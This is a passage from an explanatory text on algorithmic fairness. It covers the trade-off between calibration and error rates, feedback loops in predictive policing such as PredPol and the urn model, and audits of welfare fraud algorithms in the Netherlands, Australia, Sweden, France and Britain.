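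Adjusting the model cannot remove the conflict. Let p be the base rate, v the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and m the false negative rate. Out of N people, the model correctly flags p(1 − m)N. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Suppose a model's flags are correct equally often in two groups, and it misses the same share of true cases in each. If the outcome is more common in one group, the false positive rates must differ too, unless every flag is correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version of this in 2016, and Chouldechova proved another in 2017. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for medical risk models, therefore reports several measures of fairness and lets each hospital decide which violations it cannot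 accept.

The court could lower Group A's false positive rate to 14 per cent by flagging only about a quarter of that group's high scorers, chosen at random. It would then fail to flag 79 per cent of the people in Group A who are arrested again, and it would treat people with the same score differently because of their group.

An accurate system can therefore still be unfair. The hospital software was calibrated for cost but badly wrong about illness, so an accuracy figure means little until we know what the label measures. Even with a good label, a system will tend to flag a larger share of the innocent people in the group with the higher base rate. If a flag leads to jail, Group A bears most of the harm, but if it leads to a place in a job programme, Group B has more reason to complain, because the model misses half of its members who need one.

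### Can it be unjust to use accurate evidence?

Some philosophers think a forecast can be unfair even if it is accurate. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems that tell police where to go. One forecasts crime from historical crime records. The other has cameras spread evenly across the city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. If minority neighbourhoods have more violent crime, both systems will send more police there and expose more innocent residents to being stopped. Loi and colleagues still think the forecast is less fair.

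They argue that error rates can't explain why the forecast seems worse than the camera. The forecast would still seem worse if the police demanded stronger evidence from it, so that both systems raised false alarms equally often. The philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, which holds that acting on evidence produced by a past wrong can add to that wrong, can't explain the difference either, because the camera also sends police to places that past injustice made dangerous.

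Loi and colleagues propose a test. For evidence E about an outcome O, ask whether E would keep "its probative value about O in nearby possible worlds" that lack the relevant structural injustices. They apply it in four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes E relevant to O.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, consider a nearby world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether E would still be evidence of O.
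4. If it would, E passes the test. If not, it fails.

Historical crime records fail, on their account, because segregation and lack of investment concentrated poverty, and with it crime, in certain districts. Without that history, past crime in a district would say little about future crime there. Camera footage passes because a lens records whoever is in front of it in any society. So do records of pickpocketing at a busy station, where crowds explain the thefts. (The example depends on the cameras being evenly spread, which those in Hampton Roads are not.)

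Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Punitive uses, such as sending patrols, require more caution, while the case for supportive uses, such as better street lighting, becomes stronger. If unstable housing predicts that a patient will miss follow-up appointments, a hospital has less reason to deny treatment and more reason to help with transport.

The test does not detect every unfair use of data. The hospital software's label, cost, would pass because cost would be better evidence of illness if everyone had equal access to care. But access is unequal, so the label is misleading in practice.

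Previous convictions are a harder case, and many risk scores for defendants rely on them. Loi and colleagues suggest that in a society without racial discrimination the link between previous convictions and future crime "could well disappear". That seems too strong, because more than one mechanism connects past and future convictions. Police may watch some groups more closely, which is unjust, and a criminal record may shut people out of work, which may also be unjust. But some people also have violent habits that would last in any society.

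Suppose that 40 per cent of people with a past conviction are later convicted of another offence, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else who are convicted of a first, and that in a just society the figures would be 16 and 8 per cent. A past conviction would then double the risk instead of quadrupling it. It would still be evidence, but much weaker, and the test doesn't specify how much of its value has to survive, so it is unclear whether a conviction passes. A judge could count only the part that would survive and treat a conviction as doubling the risk. That would spare some defendants a penalty for living in an unjust society, but the judge would knowingly underestimate how likely they are to offend again, and their victims may well come from the same disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

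## Predictive policing and the feedback loop

Predictive policing uses crime forecasts to direct patrols, and those patrols can change the records used for the next forecast. Officers sent to a district notice and record offences they would otherwise have missed. This is probably the best-studied example of a feedback loop. Researchers have worked out how the loop behaves in theory, and several have studied real patrols, with results that only partly match the theory.

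### How PredPol chose places

The best-known system is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, released in 2011. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, counts almost sixty American cities that used it in 2015. PredPol divides a map into squares 500 feet on a side, about the size of a city block, and forecasts the rate of crime in each square for every shift. It borrows its formula from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while:

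λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in a square at time t, and μ is the square's constant background rate. The sum runs over all past crimes in the square, at times tᵢ. Each adds an aftershock term that fades at rate ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary today adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the rate, so the forecast triples to 0.03. About half of that increase remains after a week, and about 5 per cent after a month.

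PredPol uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and nothing about the people who live in a square. It ranks the squares by forecast crime and flags a fixed number of them, for example the top 24 in each district. The company advised officers to spend about six minutes of every hour in the flagged squares. Because the number is fixed, the 25th square gets no extra patrols even if its forecast is almost the same as the 24th's.

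The formula uses recorded crimes, so it predicts where police will next record a crime. This matters little for car theft, which most owners report, but a good deal for offences that are discovered mainly when an officer sees them.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, were the first to demonstrate the loop. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared its forecasts with a measure of drug use that did not come from the police. They derived that measure by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

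By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but two largely poor and non-white areas, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac produced a forecast for every day of 2011, the algorithm mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were about equal.

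So far the forecasts had only reproduced the pattern in the records. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime. They added 20 per cent to the crimes observed in every flagged square and used the higher totals in the next day's forecast. Compared with a run without the additions, the algorithm gave an increasingly high probability that crime was concentrated in the squares it had flagged.

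The 20 per cent is an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but not whether they do. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, also objected that the company did not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the reply). Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study used drug crimes because health surveys offer an independent check, which is rarely available for other crimes. Residents' reports are also biased, since people in some neighbourhoods call the police more readily than people in others.

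Other critics pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not be a map of drug crime. Lum replied that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The feedback loop would arise even if the records were perfectly representative at first, because they would stop being representative once patrols added the crimes they discovered.

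### An urn as a model of patrols

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled the feedback loop mathematically using an urn of coloured balls, a standard device from probability theory. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball a recorded crime in area B. Every day a police officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area it represents, so an area's chance of being patrolled equals its share of the balls. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

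If areas A and B have the same crime rate, the split of patrols depends on the starting records. When the urn starts with 80 red balls for A and 20 black balls for B, the long-run share of red varies between runs but averages 80 per cent. A therefore keeps, on average, four fifths of the patrols with half of the crime, and the department never finds out because it sees crime in B only on the few days it patrols there.

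Now suppose that an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. If x is A's share of the balls, the chance that a day adds a red ball is 0.10x, and the chance that it adds a black one is 0.11(1 − x). The red share of the new balls is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When A has 50 per cent of the balls, it gets 47.6 per cent of the new ones. When its share has fallen to 20 per cent, it gets 18.5 per cent. Because A's share of the new balls is always a little below its current share, that share keeps falling, and in the end every patrol goes to B, even though A has almost half of the crime.

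That end is too far off for any police department to reach when the rates are so close. In this model A's count grows as the 10/11th power of B's, so from an equal start B's records would have to multiply about 31 billion times before A's share fell to 10 per cent. The drift is faster if the rates differ more or if the system discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of vanishing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the simulation converged on sending all patrols to the first district, which had 56.7 per cent of the incidents.

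### What residents' reports change

Real departments also record crimes that residents report, and these arrive from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Say that the rates are 10 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B, that reports reflect those rates accurately, and that discoveries and reports each count for half. The expected additions to the urn in a day are then:

| | Added to A's record | Added to B's record |
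|---|---|---|
| Officer patrols A | 0.05 found + 0.05 reported = 0.10 | 0.15 reported |
| Officer patrols B | 0.05 reported | 0.15 found + 0.15 reported = 0.30 |

If the officer goes to A with probability x, A's record grows by 0.10x + 0.05(1 − x), or 0.05 + 0.05x. Both records together grow by 0.35 − 0.10x. The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones:

x = (0.05 + 0.05x) / (0.35 − 0.10x)

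This rearranges to x² − 3x + 0.5 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is 1.5 − √1.75 = 0.177. Area A has 25 per cent of the crime and gets 17.7 per cent of the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues give a general formula for the settling point. Let r be the rate of reported crime in an area and d the rate at which officers discover it, and let w_r and w_d be the weights of the two kinds of record. When B has the higher rate of discoveries,

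x = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_A / D), with D = w_d(d_B − d_A) and ν = ½ + w_r(r_A + r_B) / 2D

In the example D is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and ν is 0.5 + 0.2/0.2 = 1.5. The term under the root is 2.25 − 0.5 = 1.75, which gives 17.7 per cent again. Changing the weights in the same formula shows how much depends on them:

| Weight of residents' reports | A's share of patrols (its share of crime is 25%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25.0% |
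| 80% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 17.7% |
| 20% | 8.9% |
| 0% | 0% |

With equal weights, the areas with rates of 10 and 11 per cent also get nearly the right share of patrols. A gets 46.4 per cent instead of 47.6, and the runaway result disappears. So a department that relies mostly on reports faces a modest distortion, provided that people in both areas report crime equally often.

### Correcting for where the police went

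Ensign and colleagues also found a way to remove the distortion. The department leaves some of the crimes that officers discover out of the data, with a probability equal to the area's share of patrols. If A receives 90 per cent of patrols, the department leaves out 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there, but only 10 per cent of those discovered in B.

If the rates in A and B are again 10 and 30 per cent, and A gets 90 per cent of the patrols, officers find 0.09 crimes a day in A and 0.03 in B. A then appears to have three times as much crime as B, when it actually has a third as much. Discarding 90 per cent of the crimes found in A and 10 per cent of those found in B leaves 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 and 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027, which restores the true ratio of one to three. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they give less weight to people they were more likely to pick. Residents'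 reports don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where the patrol went.

A department could apply this filter to PredPol's inputs without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tested it by running PredPol 300 times over a simulated year. Without the filter, the patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right value. With it, they stayed around the right value, though with a lot of noise.

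The correction accounts for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. If they write up behaviour in one district that they ignore in another, the filtered data will still be wrong. The model also assumes that patrols find crime without preventing any, although police departments buy such software to prevent crime. Field studies are needed to determine whether patrols mainly find crime or mainly prevent it.

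### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) was the first field test of racial bias in predictive policing. It used data from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. A footnote to the published version discloses that Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol, the company behind the software.

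Every day officers in each division received a map with 20 flagged squares. Days were randomly assigned to have the squares chosen by either the algorithm or a police crime analyst, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Days when no analyst was available were excluded, leaving 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.

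The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the flagged squares. The number of arrests inside the squares, however, roughly doubled:

| Division | Arrests in squares, analyst's map | Arrests in squares, algorithm's map | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's map | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
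| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher number of crimes in the squares that the algorithm chose. Arrests per crime stayed level or fell, and total arrests in the divisions did not rise, so the algorithm seems to have moved arrests without adding to them. That may not have reassured people who lived in the flagged squares. In Southwest, the number of Black people arrested in the squares rose from 71 to 158.

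These numbers are small for detecting a shift in the racial mix of arrests. The Black share of arrests in Southwest's squares was 70 per cent with the analysts' maps and 76 per cent with the algorithm's. Chance could easily produce that difference, but it might also be real. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. They compared the algorithm with analysts, so if both sent officers to places where police arrest Black and Latino people too readily, the comparison would show no difference.

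The trial also could not have detected a feedback loop. The two kinds of map alternated from day to day in the same divisions, so both drew on the same police records, and a distortion that built up over months would have affected both. The forecasts also relied on crimes that victims mostly report themselves, which, according to the urn model, should keep any loop weak.

### A natural experiment in a large city

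Jabri, an economist, compared flagged squares with similar squares that no one had told officers to patrol. The study covers a jurisdiction of more than a million people, which Jabri promised not to name. Its PredPol forecasts used car burglary, vehicle theft, robbery, assault and calls about gunshots. On 20 November 2019 the department added home and commercial burglary, and officers began to receive the new squares. PredPol kept running the old forecasts in the background, so Jabri could see which squares it would have flagged under the old settings. To estimate the effect of the flag itself, Jabri compared squares chosen under the old settings before the change, when officers received them, with those chosen after it, when officers did not. The comparison accounts for each square's usual level of crime and its recent crimes.

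Serious property and violent crime fell by roughly 30 per cent in flagged squares, or about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift from an average of 9.3. Crime did not move to neighbouring squares, since the total for a flagged square and its eight neighbours fell by 19 per cent. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went, so these figures describe the effect of telling officers to go to the flagged squares, whether or not they went.

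The effect on arrests differed by race. In the flagged squares, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell by about 82 per cent compared with what Jabri estimates would have happened otherwise, while arrests of Black people fell by about 8 per cent. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large 8.5 per cent of the time. Including the neighbouring squares lowers that figure to 1.9 per cent, which is stronger evidence of a difference. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents also rose disproportionately. There was no sign of a racial difference in arrests for serious property crime.

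The gap in arrests for violence widened mainly because police arrested fewer white people. Officers may have treated the two groups differently, or the patrols may have deterred white offenders more. Arrest records can't distinguish between these explanations. All these estimates are based on rare events in one city.

Jabri's finding of a wider gap doesn't contradict the Los Angeles result, because the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing squares for extra patrols, while Jabri compared extra patrols with ordinary policing. Software may be no worse than an analyst even if the extra patrols affect Black and white residents differently whichever one is used to choose the squares.

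How officers act when they arrive probably matters as well. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, tested a different forecasting system in Pittsburgh for a year. They divided each police zone in two and sent extra patrols to the predicted hot spots in one half, alternating halves each week. Serious violent crime was 25.3 per cent lower in the patrolled hot spots, a difference of 24 crimes, and the number of Black and other non-white victims was 39.7 per cent lower. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no evidence of excess arrests of minorities. Pittsburgh's policy told officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and only foot patrols had a significant effect. Where Black residents are more often the victims of violence, such patrols can narrow a gap in safety, an effect that arrest counts do not measure.

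### The leaked predictions

Outsiders first saw PredPol's forecasts when journalists found millions of them on an unsecured server. In 2021 The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties. In 32 of them, the neighbourhoods that the software flagged most had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, they had a larger share of households earning under $45,000. In one part of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, PredPol made 12,187 predictions in under two years, or about 19 a day. The company said that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat predictions.

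MacDonald replied that areas got more predictions because their residents reported more crime. The Markup had no independent measure of crime, like the one Lum and Isaac had for drugs, so its analysis can't show whether the forecasts exceeded what crime rates would justify. It does show that any extra patrols that followed the forecasts would have disproportionately affected poorer people and Black and Latino people.

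Predictions can create a feedback loop only if officers act on them, and officers may often not have done so. In Plainfield, New Jersey, police records showed officers responding to fewer than 2 per cent of the predictions, though the records may be incomplete. Among the departments that released arrest data, The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests.

PredPol also knew of a way to reduce the disparity but did not adopt it. In 2018 a team led by one of its founders estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The team found an adjustment that narrowed the gap but made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company had not made the change because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

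### From places to drivers

Many departments have stopped using PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Los Angeles dropped it in 2020 to save money. The police commission's inspector general had tried to find out whether it worked and told The Markup, "we really couldn't tell". Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's later questions about the leaked forecasts, 11 had stopped using the software. Some legislatures have since banned certain kinds of predictive policing.

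Forecasts about individuals have had a similar history. In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, and warned him not to commit any crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on a list the department had compiled from arrests and locations. The *Chicago Sun-Times* later found that 85 per cent of the people with the highest scores on the city's list were Black men. Chicago scrapped the programme after the city's inspector general judged the scores unreliable.

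In the United States, the newest systems flag drivers for officers to stop. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025) carries an Associated Press investigation into a programme that monitors millions of drivers. Cameras read number plates across the country, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Officers have stopped and searched people as a result, and arrested some of them.

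In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units also examine people's financial activity. The units, called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, pass names to local police, who pull over drivers whom no one suspects of a particular crime. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* describes the case of Kyle Olson, whom the Montana Highway Patrol stopped because of financial information from the Border Patrol. The agency told reporters that it relies on "intelligence-informed analysis". Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (2026) describes the data as bank records, but according to EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, the agency won't say how it obtained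 them.

No one outside the government can yet say whether these units deepen inequality. Finding out would require the number of stops by race and income and the share of searches that found anything, both compared with stops made for other reasons. But the conditions for a feedback loop are present. Police learn what is in a car only if they search it, so smugglers who fit no pattern never enter the data, while every successful search of a flagged driver seems to confirm the pattern. The number-plate cameras add to this where they are denser in some neighbourhoods than in others. Brantingham and colleagues, who were optimistic about burglary forecasts, warned in 2018 that pessimism might be warranted if forecasts came to include personal information.

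### Which crime data feed the loop

Whether a feedback loop occurs depends mainly on how patrols affect the number of recorded crimes. Patrols increase the number of recorded drug possession, prostitution and traffic offences, because hardly anyone but the police reports them. A forecast based on these records sends officers back to places they have already patrolled. In the city Jabri studied, traffic incidents seemed to rise in flagged squares, but the department did not use them in its forecasts, so they could not contribute to the loop.

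For burglary, robbery and car theft, patrols tend to lower the count. Victims report many of these crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, and Jabri's results suggest that patrols prevent a good number of them. Suppose one square would have 10 burglaries a month without patrols and another would have 9. Police follow the forecast and patrol the first square, burglaries there fall by 30 per cent to 7, and the second square ranks higher the next month. The patrols then move to the second square, so the feedback makes them less concentrated. Lum's argument that even representative records become skewed still applies, but here the records would understate crime where police patrol most.

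Calls about gunshots are harder to interpret. Residents make many of them, but Jabri found that they increased in flagged squares, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because people were more willing to call with police nearby. The estimated increase was as large as the average number of calls, so its size is very uncertain. But the department did use these calls in its forecasts, so they could have kept a square on the list after other crime there had fallen.

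Forecasts based on victims' reports can also misallocate patrols. If two districts each have 200 burglaries a year, and residents report 160 in one and 100 in the other, the forecast will give the second district 38 per cent of the patrols instead of half. This error persists from year to year, but it doesn't grow, as it can when forecasts rely on crimes police discover themselves. People who distrust the police too much to call them get less protection, while those who call readily get more patrols, which they may not want.

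A department can therefore weaken the feedback loop by choosing which crimes it forecasts. HunchLab, a competitor of PredPol, left out drug crimes and prostitution because they depend so much on whom the police decide to target. It also spaced out its predictions so that patrols would not concentrate in one neighbourhood. PredPol also advised customers to leave out drug offences and others where officers have discretion, but it let them decide, and police in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related crime.

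## Automated checks on people who use welfare and child protection services

People who apply for welfare have to disclose their income, health, home and relationships. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that agencies then use this information to score and investigate them, and to refuse them help. People who can pay for a private therapist or a nanny leave no such records. Eubanks calls the result a "digital poorhouse", after the nineteenth-century institutions that housed destitute people under harsh conditions.

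Indiana, one of the cases in Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, automated welfare claims without scoring applicants. In 2006 the state handed much of its welfare administration to IBM and other contractors, who replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online forms. A missing signature could count as a "failure to cooperate" and end the claim. Over three years the state refused more than a million applications, 54 per cent more than in the three years before, and in 2009 the governor cancelled the contract. Los Angeles, another case in the book, scored homeless people on their answers to intimate questions about drugs, sex and mental health, and used the scores to rank them for housing. The answers stayed on file even for the many people who never got a home.

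In other countries too, people must appear in the right records to get help. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes research by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi on SISFOH, a Peruvian system that classifies households by poverty to determine who is eligible for support. The system can record a poor family as not poor.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance in advance that covers much of their childcare costs, and checks their claims later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who received these files did not know why the model had given them high scores.

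The authority could then stop the payments and ask the parents for proof of their childcare costs. Parents had to pay a small share of those costs themselves. If a family received €10,000 in a year and could not prove it had paid its own share of a few hundred euros, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. It refused normal payment plans to parents it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

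In addition to the model's selections, a special anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies and stopped the allowances of the parents who used them. In the best-known case, about 300 families lost their allowance because they were customers of one agency in Eindhoven. The model and the team affected who came under suspicion, but much of the financial damage came from the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which an unbiased model would not have changed.

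Parents, their lawyers, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws gradually exposed what had happened. In October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the repayment rule. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry published its report that December, and the government resigned a month later. Officials first estimated that the scandal had harmed about 26,000 parents, but the state has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

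### Robodebt

Australia did comparable damage with simple arithmetic, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, calculates unemployment and student benefits from what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office holds figures for the year. From 2016, a computer compared the two. If they didn't match and the person didn't supply better information, it divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

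Suppose a student earns A$13,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The computer divides A$13,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and counts A$500 as her income in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each fortnight she claimed, or A$2,600 in all, even though she owes nothing.

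Averaging annual income is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It fails for casual and seasonal workers and for people who lose a job partway through the year. These are also the people most likely to need unemployment benefits. Robodebt therefore harmed people in insecure work more than others, even though it used no machine learning, scores or data about group membership.

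Before Robodebt, staff looked into mismatches themselves and often asked employers for details. The scheme made recipients disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. At the scheme's peak, the agency sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year.

In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged such a debt in the Federal Court after the government took her tax refund to pay it. The government conceded that November that the debt had no legal basis, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2021 a judge approved a settlement and found that the state had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023.

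### What audits of European fraud models found

Several European agencies use machine learning to choose whom to investigate. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained Rotterdam's model, which used 315 pieces of information to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year. Women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch tended to score higher. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the bias fell mainly on migrant mothers in deprived areas, and that the city could have found it beforehand by examining the model's categories. Rotterdam has dropped the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups more often.

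France's family benefits agency, CNAF, also told the journalists that it had never audited its model for bias. The agency scores households every month, and its data cover about 32 million people. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of earlier versions and found that a low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. This may be partly because the model predicts overpayments, and people whose jobs and incomes often change have more chances to make an honest mistake on a form.

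Checking whether a model is wrong about a group requires outcomes for people it did not flag as well as for those it did, because a high average score for the group could be accurate. Sweden's social insurance agency had this data because it had investigated some claims at random. In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed about 6,000 investigations from 2017 into a benefit for parents who stay at home with a sick child. The agency's model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. It was also poor at finding men and richer people who had cheated.

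Outsiders know least about Denmark's automated checks. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that the Danish benefits agency could use up to 60 models, including one for detecting people who falsely claim to live alone and another that uses ties to countries outside the European Economic Area as a factor. Amnesty called this discriminatory, but did not have the outcome data to calculate error rates for each group. The investigators wrote for the Global Investigative Journalism Network that a company that helped build the models refused to discuss its contracts, citing confidentiality.

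### Britain's models and the Universal Credit test

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud, and DWP staff decide on the requests it flags. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

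A February 2024 fairness analysis of the DWP's fraud detection system found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly, *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. Its next assessment also looked at what staff did with flagged requests (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be flagged than younger ones, but staff were less likely to reject their flagged requests. This is strong evidence that the model was too suspicious of older claimants, and the department promised to retrain it.

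The result for nationality is harder to interpret. The model flagged people from abroad more often than UK nationals, but staff then rejected the same share of flagged requests from each group. As with the COMPAS scores, flags can be equally reliable for both groups and still fall on a larger share of the honest people in one of them, who then wait needlessly for their money. The comparison also assumes that staff are fair. If they are more willing to reject foreigners' requests, the model will look more accurate for foreigners than it is.

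After seeing classified material, the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". However, other inputs can act as proxies for nationality. Nobody has been able to test for racial bias, because the department lacks the data. Trendall reports that Amnesty told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

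Claimants can also face a Targeted Case Review, in which officials check an existing Universal Credit claim and ask for documents such as bank statements. By March 2025 the department had reviewed over a million claims, with a target of 5,930 staff for the work, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). According to CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, the department estimated that about 30 per cent of reviews would find something incorrect, so most should find nothing wrong. A review can still be hard on the claimant. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), one disabled woman said the department had reviewed her claim repeatedly although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts.

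*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (International Business Times UK, November 2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. The department said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the figures differed between protected groups. The department answered in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no breakdown. The answer is consistent with the November test, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and is not formally a fraud investigation. But a claimant who has to hand over bank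 statements may not feel much difference between the two.

The test could be informative if the department also reviewed a random sample of claims, as the Swedish agency did, and published the results for each group.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

These agencies mostly looked for bias late or not at all, so their failures don't show what a careful agency could achieve. Amsterdam is a harder test of the claim that such models deepen inequality. Its welfare department built a model, Smart Check, to help it investigate fewer applicants, find a higher share of incorrect applications and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents, and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally release.

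Smart Check scored each application using 15 facts about the applicant, including housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or ethnicity. It labelled applications scoring above 0.56 "investigation-worthy". An investigator could then ask for bank statements, call the applicant in or visit their home. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one official confirmed that the case deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

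The city had to choose what to count as fair. The figures that Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model show how much this choice matters:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

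The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When the city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

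To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records mark 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating, but only 50 of 100 Western ones. Weighting each of those 60 at 0.92 and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants at 1.125 lowers the non-Western rate to 55 per cent. Adjusting the weights in the opposite direction for Western applicants raises the Western rate to 55 per cent. The model is then less likely to penalise features that merely correlate with nationality.

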